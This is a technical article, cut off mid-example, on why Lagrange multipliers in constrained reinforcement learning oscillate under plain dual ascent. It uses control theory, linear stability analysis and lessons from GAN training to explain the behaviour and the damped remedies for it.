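# Multiplier oscillation, constraint overshoot and damped Lagrangian updates in reinforcement learning

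## Constrained reinforcement learning and the cost multiplier

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which the agent must keep below a limit. A delivery robot might earn reward for every parcel and incur cost for every collision. The most common training method puts a weight on the cost, called the Lagrange multiplier, which increases during training while the agent exceeds the limit and decreases while it stays under. This method is simple, but the cost and the weight often oscillate. When the cost exceeds the limit, the weight rises until the agent becomes overcautious, then the weight falls and the cost rises again. Most of the remedies come from control engineering and the mathematics of two-player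 games.

### The constrained problem

A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state of its environment. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters. After every action the environment supplies a new state, a reward and a cost. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1 at each step. J(π) stands for the return that a policy earns on average, and J_C(π) for the same sum taken over costs. The cost limit, d, is the largest average cost that the designer will accept. The problem is then:

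maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The formal model for constrained reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward function, and one or more cost functions, each with a limit. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which Routledge describes as a study of a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, studied the Lagrangian approach for models with a countable number of states.

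*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed the formalism as the standard way to state safety requirements. It also introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots cross a cluttered floor to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes. A step with an unsafe contact costs 1 and any other step costs 0. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the limit in the paper's experiments was 25, so a policy passes if it averages no more than 25 unsafe steps per episode. Because the limit applies to the average, a policy also passes if half its episodes cost 0 and half cost 50.

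Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward is simpler than adjusting a multiplier during training, but the right penalty is hard to choose. In *Safety Gym* (2019), Ray and colleagues at OpenAI give the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the fine is too small, the car earns more by driving recklessly. They point out that nobody can check beforehand which penalty will produce a given level of safety, and that too severe a penalty may stop the agent from learning anything. Searching for the right penalty is possible but takes many training runs. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues trained policies at 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight tasks. This sweep took up most of a study of 2,480 training runs and about 57,000 processor-core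 hours, and the best weight depended heavily on the task.

### The Lagrangian, the price and the saddle point

The alternative is to choose the limit and let the algorithm find the weight. The Lagrangian combines return and cost in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is the weight on the cost. Training treats the expression as a game in which the policy is chosen to maximize L and the multiplier to minimize it. When a policy's cost exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers L without bound, so no policy that violates the limit can be the solution. When the cost is below the limit, the bracket is negative and L is smallest at λ = 0, which removes the penalty.

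Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes λ as a learned price of constraint violation. The economic term is quite exact, because at the solution λ is the extra return gained by permitting one more unit of cost. In the results of Spoor and colleagues, this value differs greatly between tasks. When a simple robot drove to a series of goals, training with an automatically adjusted multiplier gave a return of 6.6 under a cost limit of 10 and 22.8 under a limit of 25, or roughly one extra unit of return for each extra unit of permitted cost. When the robot drove in circles, the same two limits gave returns of 42.4 and 41.8, a difference well inside the spread between runs.

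At a saddle point, the policy π⋆ maximizes L with the multiplier fixed at λ⋆, and λ⋆ minimizes L with the policy fixed at π⋆. The name comes from the shape of L, which has a maximum in one direction and a minimum in the other. If λ⋆ is above zero, the cost at the saddle point equals the limit. If the policy with the highest reward already has a cost below the limit, λ⋆ is zero and the constraint has no effect.

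It is not obvious that such a point exists for reinforcement learning, because the problem is not convex. In general, choosing λ first and then the best policy for it gives only an upper bound on the return that a constrained policy can reach. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the bound is tight if rewards are bounded and at least one policy meets the constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). The proof describes a policy by the share of discounted time it spends on each state-action pair. Return and cost are both linear in those shares, and any mixture of two policies' shares can be achieved by a single policy. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the cost limit, which makes the bound tight. For neural networks the result holds approximately, and the error shrinks as the network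 becomes better able to imitate arbitrary policies.

The theorem concerns where the solution lies, not how training reaches it. The convergence results assume that the policy updates on a faster time scale than the multiplier. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) note in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the agent may therefore go through many policies that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

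### Plain dual ascent

The usual rule for the multiplier follows from the slope of L. If λ increases by a small amount, L falls by that amount times the violation, so the multiplier side should raise λ when the cost is too high and lower it when the cost is under the limit:

new λ = max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d))

This is plain dual ascent. The multiplier step size α sets how far λ moves per update, and the policy has its own step size, η. The maximum with zero is a projection that replaces any negative result with zero. Without it, a long stretch of low cost would push λ below zero, and the training objective would then reward the agent for incurring cost.

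The user chooses α and the starting value of λ in this rule. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a tutorial for an open-source safe reinforcement learning library, warns that results are sensitive to both. Large values can reduce the agent's reward, while small ones can leave it violating the constraint.

### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian combines this rule with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm that limits how far a single update can move the policy. Ray and colleagues tested it on 18 Safety Gym tasks. On average, its final policies had 2.6% of unconstrained PPO's excess cost, meaning cost above the limit, but earned only 24% of its return. Constrained Policy Optimization, which solves a small constrained problem at every update, earned 78% of the return but had 59% of the excess cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint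 Inference* (2026) still calls PPO-Lagrangian a standard approach.

One iteration goes as follows.

1. The agent runs its current policy and records states, actions, rewards and costs. In Ray and colleagues' experiments with the two simpler robots a batch held 30,000 steps, or thirty episodes.
2. The program adds up the cost of each episode and takes the average. This is its estimate of J_C(π).
3. Plain dual ascent turns that estimate into a new λ.
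4. PPO updates the policy on a combined advantage, A_R − λA_C, and then updates its predictors of reward and cost.

The reward advantage A_R of an action is how much the return after that action exceeds the policy's average return from the same state. The cost advantage A_C is the same comparison for cost. PPO makes an action more likely when its combined advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. These changes stop improving PPO's objective once they move the action's probability outside a narrow band around its old value.

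Computing A_C requires a cost critic, a second neural network that predicts the future cost from any given state. Its predictions help estimate how individual actions affect cost. An episode's total cost of 40 doesn't show which of a thousand steps caused it, but the critic's predictions can show that a particular turn made collisions more likely than usual. The multiplier λ is updated from the costs the agent actually incurred, which Stooke and colleagues sum without discounting, and not from the critic's predictions. A badly trained critic therefore misdirects the policy, but λ still tracks the true cost. Stooke and colleagues also keep the cost critic separate from the reward critic, whereas some earlier methods trained one network on reward and weighted cost together. They separate the two because λ may change quickly, and every change would make a joint critic's predictions out of date.

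Implementations differ in two small ways that affect training curves. OmniSafe's code divides the combined advantage by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues do, so that a large multiplier does not produce a huge policy step. At λ = 3, for example, reward gets a quarter of the weight and cost three quarters. The code also updates λ before the policy, while the library's tutorial describes the opposite order, in which the policy update uses a multiplier that is one batch older.

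Bista's example of a drone that relays mobile traffic can illustrate the effect of changing λ. The drone can fly to a busy spot at high power, hover at moderate power, or return to its charger. Suppose the cost is 1 for each step on which messages arrive too late, with a limit of 25 per episode, α = 0.02 and a current λ of 1.9. If the latest batch averages 40 late steps per episode, 15 above the limit, the new multiplier is 1.9 + 0.02 × 15 = 2.2. The table applies Bista's advantages at both values of λ and at 4, the value he uses.

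| Action | A_R | A_C | Combined, λ = 1.9 | Combined, λ = 2.2 | Combined, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to the busy spot | 5.2 | 1.4 | 2.54 | 2.12 | −0.4 |
| Hover | 2.8 | 0.2 | 2.42 | 2.36 | 2.0 |
| Return to charger | 0.7 | −0.5 | 1.65 | 1.80 | 2.7 |

Before the update the busy spot scores best, and after it hovering does. Dividing by 1 + λ wouldn't change the ranking, because it would shrink all the scores in a column by the same factor. Suppose the next eight batches average 30 late steps. The cost is much lower than before, but each batch still adds 0.1 to λ, which reaches 3.0. From that value upward, the charger scores highest, and PPO pushes the policy hardest towards keeping the drone there, where it serves nobody. This policy is over-conservative because it gives up reward to keep the cost far below the limit. The multiplier falls only after the measured cost drops below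 25.

### The language of feedback control

Control engineers have names for each part of this arrangement. Suppose someone in a shower with a long pipe wants the water at 38 degrees but feels it at 30. The target is 38 degrees, and the error is the eight-degree difference. The person adjusting the hot tap is the controller, and the delay is the time hot water takes to travel up the pipe.

The person can use the error in three ways. The proportional term opens the tap in proportion to how far the water is below 38 now. It acts at once, but the tap closes again as the water warms, so the temperature tends to settle a little short of 38. The integral term opens the tap a bit further for every second the water stays cold, so the tap's position reflects the sum of all past errors. This removes the lasting shortfall, but the tap keeps opening while hot water is already on its way, and the person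 can get scalded. The derivative term eases the tap back when the water is warming fast, even if it has not yet reached 38.

In constrained reinforcement learning, the target is the cost limit, the error is the measured cost minus that limit, and the controller is the rule that sets λ. The delay arises because the policy needs several updates before a new λ changes its behaviour much, and PPO lengthens the delay by restricting the size of each update. Plain dual ascent has only the integral term, and Stooke and colleagues proposed adding the proportional and derivative terms. Unlike shower water, which can be too hot or too cold, the cost breaks the constraint only when it is above the limit. Moving past the limit in either direction still counts as overshoot, because a cost far below it usually means lost reward.

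### When violations during training matter

Whether an overshoot does harm depends on where the agent learns. OpenAI describes a factory robot arm that flails at random early in training and could hit people working nearby. Stooke and colleagues mention a less dramatic case, wear on a robot's parts and surroundings. With real users, the harm may not be physical. Ray and colleagues list false answers to questions about medical emergencies and recommendations of psychologically harmful content. In such settings, every intermediate policy is in effect deployed. Chow, Nachum and colleagues, who work on robot navigation, therefore ask for near-safe policies both during training and at convergence, and Stooke and colleagues write the limit as a condition on every policy from the first update to the last.

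Ray and colleagues accept that unsafe exploration is usually no concern in a simulator, where a collision hurts nobody. A team that will deploy only the final policy can tolerate unsafe behavior during training and judge the result by that policy's return and cost. Ray and colleagues report both, along with the average cost per step over all of training for those who also care about safety during training.

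Oscillation is still a nuisance in simulation. If the cost swings between 10 and 60 around a limit of 25, the last policy may be unsafe or over-conservative depending on when the compute budget runs out. The team can save policies during training and test them afterwards, but that takes extra evaluation, and the cost may have crossed the limit too quickly for any saved policy to combine a safe cost with a good return. Bista adds that in physical systems even a well-behaved multiplier controls only expected cost, and engineers often still need a separate safeguard that blocks dangerous actions.

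## Why plain dual ascent lags, overshoots and cycles

The swings come from the update rule and would occur even if every cost measurement were exact. Under plain dual ascent, the multiplier grows until the violation ends, and by then it is usually too large.

### The multiplier as a running sum

Let e_t be the error in batch t, meaning the measured cost minus the limit. Each update adds αe_t to λ. As long as the projection at zero doesn't intervene, t updates give

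λ_t = λ_0 + α(e_0 + e_1 + … + e_{t−1})

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, unroll the rule this way to show that it is pure integral control. The present error counts exactly as much in the sum as an error of the same size from a thousand updates ago, when the policy was quite different.

In the drone example, nine batches above the limit raised λ to 3.0. The rule lowers λ only after batches below the limit. With the same α of 0.02, bringing λ back to 2.2 takes later errors that add up to −40, for example eight batches with 20 late steps each instead of the permitted 25.

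If training ends at the saddle point and λ never touches zero on the way, the errors over the whole run must add up to (λ⋆ − λ_0)/α. Any violation beyond that amount has to be offset by an equal amount of cost below the limit.

### A quarter cycle apart

λ rises after every batch with a positive error, however small, so it reaches its peak just as the violation ends. At that moment the cost is right and the penalty is at its largest. The policy goes on reducing its cost, and λ starts to fall, slowly at first because the errors are still small. By the time λ is back near the correct value, the cost is close to its lowest point. λ then continues down, the penalty becomes too weak, and the cost climbs back through the limit while λ is near its minimum.

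The multiplier curve looks like the cost curve shifted right by a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues show such a run and describe the 90-degree shift as typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

The shift alone would not keep a cycle going, but the policy also adds a lag. A gradient step changes the parameters by an amount that depends on λ, so λ mainly sets how fast the cost changes, and the cost level is the sum of those changes. Accumulating a wave delays it by a quarter cycle, since the total peaks where the wave crosses zero. Together, the two delays make half a cycle. The other half comes from the minus sign in front of the penalty, which makes the cost fall when λ is high. Each swing therefore drives the next, and the cycle dies out only if something in the loop damps it.

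### The damped oscillator

Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization* (1988), identified what removes the energy. They wanted neural networks to satisfy constraints exactly, and proposed extra "neurons" that estimate Lagrange multipliers. Their problem is to minimize a function f(x) subject to g(x) = 0. In reinforcement learning x holds the policy parameters, f is the return with its sign reversed, and g is the cost minus the limit. With training time treated as continuous, the policy and multiplier updates become

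dx/dt = −∇f − λ∇g

dλ/dt = αg

where ∇ denotes the gradient, the vector of slopes with respect to each parameter. (Stooke and colleagues added the α.) Now differentiate the first equation with respect to time. Its right-hand side changes for two reasons: the slopes change as x moves, and λ changes as well. The result is

d²x/dt² = −(∇²f + λ∇²g) dx/dt − (dλ/dt)∇g

The symbol ∇² denotes the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. Replacing dλ/dt by αg and moving everything to one side gives

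d²x/dt² + A dx/dt + αg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This is the equation of a mass on a spring with friction. The last term is the spring force, which pulls the parameters towards the region where the cost equals the limit, and pulls harder the further away they are. The damping matrix A provides the friction. Without a multiplier, gradient descent has no inertia and stops wherever the slope is zero. Accumulating the error in λ adds inertia, so the parameters can overshoot the point where the constraint holds.

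Platt and Barr prove convergence with an energy argument. The energy is ½|dx/dt|² + ½αg², where the first term is kinetic energy and the second is the energy stored in the spring. It changes at the rate −(dx/dt)ᵀA(dx/dt). If the damping matrix A is positive definite, there is friction in every direction, so the energy keeps falling and the state, if it stays bounded, settles where the constraint holds. In their applications, a route-planning problem with a quadratic objective settled, but a signal-decoding problem with a linear objective, which has no curvature, oscillated without damping until they added a penalty term.

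The step size α appears in the spring term but not in A. The friction comes from the curvature of the return and the cost, so a larger α stiffens the spring without adding friction. Platt and Barr write that, as a result, the state begins to oscillate around the constraint as the constraint is weighted more heavily, and that with still more weight the state oscillates faster and takes longer to settle.

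Friction isn't guaranteed to be positive when the policy is a neural network. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) points out that the Lagrangian can curve the wrong way in some directions even at a correct solution. Plain gradient steps on the policy and multiplier cannot converge to such a solution, whatever the step sizes. Where they can converge, they often move in and out of the permitted region many times first.

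### The linear loop

Exact conditions for oscillation need a simpler problem. Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, reduces the policy to a single number θ. His motivating case is a program that bids for online advertising space and must keep to a daily budget. The return is −aθ²/2 and the constraint is cθ + b ≤ 0. The constant a is the curvature of the return and c is the change in cost per unit of θ. The return is highest at θ = 0, where the policy violates the constraint by b. The two updates are

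new θ = θ − η(aθ + cλ)

new λ = max(0, λ + α(cθ + b))

Neither update changes anything at θ⋆ = −b/c and λ⋆ = ab/c², which is the saddle point. Let x = θ − θ⋆ and y = λ − λ⋆ be the deviations from it. The constants cancel and, with the projection left out, every update multiplies the pair (x, y) by the same step matrix:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| **new x** | 1 − ηa | −ηc |
| **new y** | αc | 1 |

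The eigenvalues of this matrix determine how the deviations develop. They solve z² − (2 − ηa)z + (1 − ηa + ηαc²) = 0. If they are complex, the deviations rotate, so cost and multiplier take turns being too high and too low. This happens when η²a² − 4ηαc², the discriminant of the equation, is negative:

r = α/η > a²/(4c²)

The rotation dies out if the eigenvalues have a size below 1. For a complex pair the squared size equals the determinant of the matrix, 1 − ηa + ηαc². It is below 1 when

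αc² < a

With the small step sizes used in practice, this is also the only condition that matters when the eigenvalues are real.

The continuous equation needed only positive friction, not the condition αc² < a. The term ηαc² arises because each update uses the other variable's old value. If the program updates λ first and uses the new value in the policy update, as OmniSafe's code does, the determinant becomes 1 − ηa and the condition disappears, though very large steps still diverge. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien note that this alternating order is often preferred because it has stronger guarantees for some problems and requires no extra computation.

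For small step sizes the swings have a frequency of about c√(ηα) radians per update and shrink at a rate of about ηa/2. The damping ratio is the second divided by the first:

ζ ≈ (a/2c)√(η/α) = a/(2c√r)

Critical damping, ζ = 1, falls at r = a²/(4c²), the threshold found above. Beyond it, multiplying r by 100 divides ζ by 10.

### Step sizes in public code and in convergence proofs

Baelde read the default step sizes out of three widely used codebases in August 2026.

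| Codebase and algorithm | Policy step size η | Multiplier step size α | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety-starter-agents, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 167 |
| OmniSafe, PPOLag | 0.0003 | 0.035 | 117 |
| Safe-Policy-Optimization, single agent | 0.0003 | 0.035 | 117 |

If a and c are similar in size, the loop oscillates whenever r exceeds about a quarter, and all three defaults are several hundred times higher than that.

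The convergence proofs instead assume a slow multiplier. Baelde traces this assumption to a 2005 proof by Vivek Borkar, in which the critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. The policy then has time to settle while λ hardly changes. In the linear model this corresponds to r far below 1, where the loop does not oscillate. The proofs are correct, but they have little bearing on the settings in the table. Practitioners choose a fast multiplier anyway, to end violations sooner. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists sensitivity to the relative step sizes and oscillation near the constraint boundary as known weaknesses of the method.

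The numbers in the table are only a rough guide to how a real run will behave. All three programs update the multiplier once per batch and the policy many times (Stooke and colleagues make eight passes over each batch), so the policy moves further between multiplier updates than η suggests. Baelde therefore treats each r as an upper bound. Most policies also train with the Adam optimizer, which rescales each step according to the recent size of the gradients, and the linear analysis doesn't cover it. The threshold depends on units too. Counting each collision as 10 instead of 1 makes c ten times larger and the threshold a hundred times lower.

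Curvature and sensitivity also change as the policy learns, and λ is part of the damping matrix, so a run can be well damped early on and oscillate later with the same step sizes. The nominal ratio can be far off even in a very simple task. Baelde trained a small agent using plain gradient steps with η = 0.003 and α = 0.1. The nominal r was 33, but the response he measured corresponded to 58. The agent averaged its cost over the last ten steps before updating λ, which introduced a short delay that cut the damping ratio from 0.063 to 0.034.

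### A worked run

Take a = b = c = 1, η = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the reference values in Baelde's experiments, and start from θ = 0 and λ = 0. The policy begins at its highest return and violates the constraint by 1. The saddle point is at θ⋆ = −1 and λ⋆ = 1. The stability condition holds easily, since αc² is 0.1 and a is 1, but r is 100 and the threshold for oscillation is 0.25. The formula gives ζ ≈ 0.05 (0.045 without the small-step approximation) and a period of about 630 updates. Applying the two updates repeatedly, with the projection in place, produces this course:

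| Update | Constraint value cθ + b | λ | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | 0 | Start |
| 10 | +1.00 | 1.0 | λ reaches its correct value |
| 162 | 0 | 10.3 | Violation ends and λ peaks |
| 315 | −0.87 | 1.9 | Cost is at its lowest |
| 337 | −0.85 | 0 | λ reaches zero and stays there |
| 950 | 0 | 0 | Cost returns to the limit |
| 1,100 | +0.09 | 0.9 | Second violation peaks |

The multiplier λ reaches its correct value λ⋆ after ten updates, but the policy has hardly moved by then, so the error is still almost 1 and λ keeps growing by nearly 0.1 per update. It ends up at ten times the correct value because the errors over the first 162 updates add up to 103, while a total of 10 would have brought λ to λ⋆.

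The excess speeds up the correction. If λ had stayed at 1 from the tenth update onwards, the violation would have shrunk by only a thousandth per update. Halving it would have taken about 690 updates, and the errors would eventually have added up to roughly 1,000. A high multiplier is useful while the violation lasts, but plain dual ascent cannot lower the multiplier until the violation ends.

The cost stays below the limit from update 162 to update 950, so the policy is over-conservative throughout that period, at times severely. At the lowest point the return is −1.74, compared with −0.5 at the saddle point.

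The linear model leaves out the projection, so it diverges from the actual run after update 337. In the model, λ falls to about −7 and the cost swings back to a violation of 0.75. In the actual run, λ stops at zero and the policy drifts back towards the limit, driven by the return alone. This drift is slow, so the next violation reaches only 0.09. After that, λ swings around 1 without touching zero, so the linear model applies again.

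### Swing size and damping

The second violation is much smaller than the first, although the step sizes and the damping ratio haven't changed. Baelde uses an energy that explains the difference:

V = αx² + ηy²

Here x and y are again the deviations of θ and λ from the saddle point. In continuous time, V falls at the rate 2ηαax². With little damping, V changes slowly, and during a swing its value mostly shifts back and forth between its two terms.

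Suppose first that the cost is exactly at the limit but λ is off by δ. All the energy is then in the second term, ηδ². When that energy has moved into the first term, x is δ√(η/α), so the constraint value swings by about cδ/√r. At update 950 of the worked run, δ is 1 and r is 100, so the predicted swing is 0.1, which damping reduces to 0.09. A larger α makes this kind of swing smaller because λ reaches its correct value after less accumulated violation.

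If the policy itself starts in violation, as it did at update 0, nearly all the energy is in the first term, αx², and the cost can rebound almost as far on the other side of the limit. Only damping makes the rebound smaller. A larger α lowers the damping ratio and also enlarges the swing of the multiplier, which is about √r times that of θ. This is why λ rose so far above 1.

The next table compares four multiplier step sizes, with all other settings the same as in the worked run. The runs in the fourth and fifth columns start from θ = λ = 0. Those in the last column start with the cost at the limit and λ = 0.

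| α | r | ζ | Updates until the violation ends | Largest fall below the limit | Violation caused by the wrong λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 5 | Never; halved after 70,000 | None | 0.96 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.50 | 2,400 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.16 | 550 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.045 | 160 | 0.87 | 0.09 |

The convergence proofs apply to the regime in the first row. Nothing oscillates there, but a policy that starts at the limit drifts almost all the way to the unconstrained optimum before λ catches up. Further down the table, violations become shorter, and those caused by a wrong multiplier also become smaller. However, the rebound after an initial violation grows, so no single α is best in all three columns.

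In the last three rows, the swings halve in size every 1,390 to 1,540 updates, so the time they take to die out hardly depends on α, even as the damping ratio falls. Their period, however, drops from about 7,300 updates to 630, so the cost crosses the limit far more often in the same stretch of training.

Stooke and colleagues found that cost oscillations shrank and finally vanished as they raised the multiplier step size α, which seems to contradict a damping ratio that falls with α. The distinction above may help explain this result, a question Baelde leaves open. An agent whose cost climbs to the limit as it learns to earn reward gets there with λ too low, as in the last column, and in that case a larger α does reduce the swing. Baelde suggests a different explanation, that a faster loop no longer responds at the frequencies at which policy improvement disturbs it. Neither explanation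 has been tested on Stooke and colleagues' tasks.

Disturbances continue throughout a real run because batches are noisy and each improvement in the policy changes the multiplier that the constraint requires. This makes weak damping matter more, because small disturbances at the right frequency add up. Baelde computed the effect of moving the constraint level b up and down by 0.1. When the level changed very slowly, λ followed it with a total swing of 0.2, exactly as much as the correct value moved. At the worst frequency, the swing was 0.29 for r = 1, 2.1 for r = 10 and 22 for r = 100. The last two figures again ignore the projection, which would cut off the lower part of each swing at zero.

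## Why gradient steps circle a saddle point, and what GAN training showed

The curvature a is the only source of damping in the linear loop. When a is zero, the damping ratio is also zero, and the loop reduces to a standard example from game theory. One player chooses x to minimize the product xy, the other chooses y to maximize it, and the saddle point is at x = y = 0. Here x is the policy's deviation from the solution and y is the multiplier's.

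### Gradient steps on xy

The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. If both players move at once with step size η, the updates are

new x = x − ηy

new y = y + ηx

This is the step matrix of the linear loop with a = 0, c = 1 and α = η. Its eigenvalues solve (z − 1)² + η² = 0, so they are 1 ± iη. The imaginary part makes the pair (x, y) rotate. The size of both eigenvalues is √(1 + η²), which is above 1 for every step size. Squaring and adding the two updates gives the same result directly, because the cross terms cancel:

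(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

The distance from the solution therefore grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) on every step, wherever the players start. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) explains this geometrically. With infinitely small steps the players would follow a circle around the solution, but a step of finite length leaves the circle along its tangent and ends up slightly outside. Smaller steps reduce the drift but don't remove it. At η = 0.01, a full turn takes about 628 steps and adds 3% to the distance.

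The outcome changes if the players take turns. Suppose x moves first and y responds to the new x:

new y = y + η(new x)

The determinant of the step matrix falls from 1 + η² to 1, and for η below 2 both eigenvalues have magnitude 1. The players now stay on a tilted ellipse where x² + y² − ηxy is constant. Bailey and colleagues prove a general version for many dimensions and two different step sizes. The table compares the two schemes for η = 0.5, starting from x = 1 and y = 0.

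| Step | At once: x, y | Distance | In turn: x, y | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 0.5 | 1.12 | 1, 0.5 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.75, 1 | 1.25 | 0.75, 0.88 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.25, 1.38 | 1.40 | 0.31, 1.03 | 1.08 |
| 4 | −0.44, 1.5 | 1.56 | −0.20, 0.93 | 0.95 |

After 100 simultaneous steps, the distance from the solution is about 70,000. With alternating steps, it always stays between 0.89 and 1.15, so the players neither diverge from the solution nor converge to it.

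Giving the players different step sizes does not help, because the eigenvalues depend only on the product ηα. A fast policy with a slow multiplier therefore behaves like two equal step sizes with the same product. Even with the very slow multiplier used in the convergence proofs, the policy has no point to converge to, because x moves in one direction without end if y is fixed at any nonzero value.

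### What GAN training showed

Much of what researchers know about this rotation comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. In a GAN, one neural network, the generator, turns random numbers into images or other data, and another, the discriminator, scores how real a sample looks. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell real samples from generated ones and the generator to make that harder. The two networks have opposed objectives, like the policy and the multiplier, and GANs became notorious for unstable training.

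Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, traced the instability to complex eigenvalues. Near a solution, the gradients of both players are approximately linear in their parameters. If an eigenvalue of that linear system is −u ± iv, where u measures the pull towards the solution and v the speed of rotation, simultaneous steps of size h converge only if

h < 2u/(u² + v²)

With u = 1 and no rotation (v = 0), any step size h below 2 works. Raising v to 10 lowers the bound to about 0.02, and with u = 0 no step size works. For the linear loop with equal step sizes, the formula reduces to αc² < a.

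They also trained a small GAN on eight narrow clusters of points arranged in a circle. During 20,000 simultaneous steps, the generator's output jumped between clusters and never covered all eight. Most of the eigenvalues they measured near the solution were close to purely imaginary, so the updates rotated around the solution with very little pull toward it. Their remedy, consensus optimization, penalizes the squared length of both players' gradients. In the product game this penalty is a multiple of x² + y², so it adds the missing curvature.

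A year later, *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduced the problem to a GAN with two parameters, the Dirac-GAN. All the real data sit at 0, the generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator is a straight line with slope ψ. Close to the solution, the objective is a constant multiple of θψ plus a constant. The discriminator's slope pushes θ towards 0 and keeps growing until θ gets there. The slope is therefore steepest when θ reaches 0 and carries it past the target, just as the multiplier peaks when the violation ends. Simultaneous steps spiral outwards, while alternating steps go round in stable cycles. Using separate learning rates for the two networks did not help in the paper's tests.

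The Dirac-GAN is an extreme case of an instability that arises when the real data occupy a thin set, such as a point or a surface in a larger space. Earlier work had proved convergence near the solution, under suitable assumptions, for data spread over the whole space. For thin data, adding noise to the samples or penalizing the discriminator's gradient restores this convergence.

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, separate the pull from the rotation in any game with smooth losses. They collect the derivatives of every player's gradient in one matrix and split it into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. For the linear loop, with each player minimizing its own loss, the split is

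| | Full matrix | Symmetric part | Antisymmetric part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy row** | a, c | a, 0 | 0, c |
| **Multiplier row** | −c, 0 | 0, 0 | −c, 0 |

A game with only a symmetric part is a potential game, in which all players in effect descend one shared function, and gradient steps converge. A game with only an antisymmetric part is a Hamiltonian game. It conserves a quantity, much as a frictionless pendulum conserves energy, and in the product game that quantity is (x² + y²)/2. Most games mix the two parts. Symplectic gradient adjustment corrects the gradient by using the antisymmetric part to bend each step inwards. The correction takes about as much computation as two extra gradients per step.

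Changing the momentum is a correction that takes less computation. Standard momentum adds a fraction β of the previous change to each update, which speeds up ordinary minimization. In *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*, Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018) noticed that successful GAN papers had been using less and less momentum, and studied what happens when β is negative. A negative β subtracts part of the previous change and acts as friction. On the product game, simultaneous steps diverged at every momentum value they studied. Alternating steps diverged with positive momentum, circled with none, and converged with a suitable negative value. In the example from the table, setting β = −0.5 for x alone halves the distance about every 24 steps.

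The same group trained image-generating GANs on two standard datasets and found that negative momentum in the discriminator generally improved the samples. *On the Suboptimality of Negative Momentum for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, 2020) later showed that the method also speeds up convergence near the solution when both players' objectives are curved, but not to the best possible rate.

### The Lagrangian in visit frequencies

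The product game would matter little here if constrained reinforcement learning reliably supplied its own curvature, but it does not. Describing a policy by its visits to state-action pairs, as Paternain and colleagues do in their proof, makes this clear. Let μ(s, a) be the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t counting γᵗ. The Lagrangian is then

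L(μ, λ) = Σ μ(s, a) · reward(s, a) − λ(Σ μ(s, a) · cost(s, a) − d)

The Lagrangian is bilinear, meaning it is linear in μ for fixed λ and linear in λ for fixed μ, so its second derivatives with respect to μ alone or λ alone are zero. The conditions that make μ achievable are also linear. No frequency can be negative, and the discounted visits to a state must equal the starts in that state plus the discounted arrivals. The constrained problem therefore maximizes a linear function under linear constraints, which makes it a linear program, as Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) note in *ReLOAD*. Lagrangians of linear programs always have this bilinear form, which Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) use in *Last-Iterate Convergence* to link games and constrained optimization.

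Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, give an example small enough to solve by hand. Restated in terms of cost, an agent chooses between two levers. Lever A pays 1 and costs 1, lever B pays and costs nothing, and the cost limit is 0.3. If p is the probability of choosing A, then

L = p − λ(p − 0.3) = 0.3 − (p − 0.3)(λ − 1)

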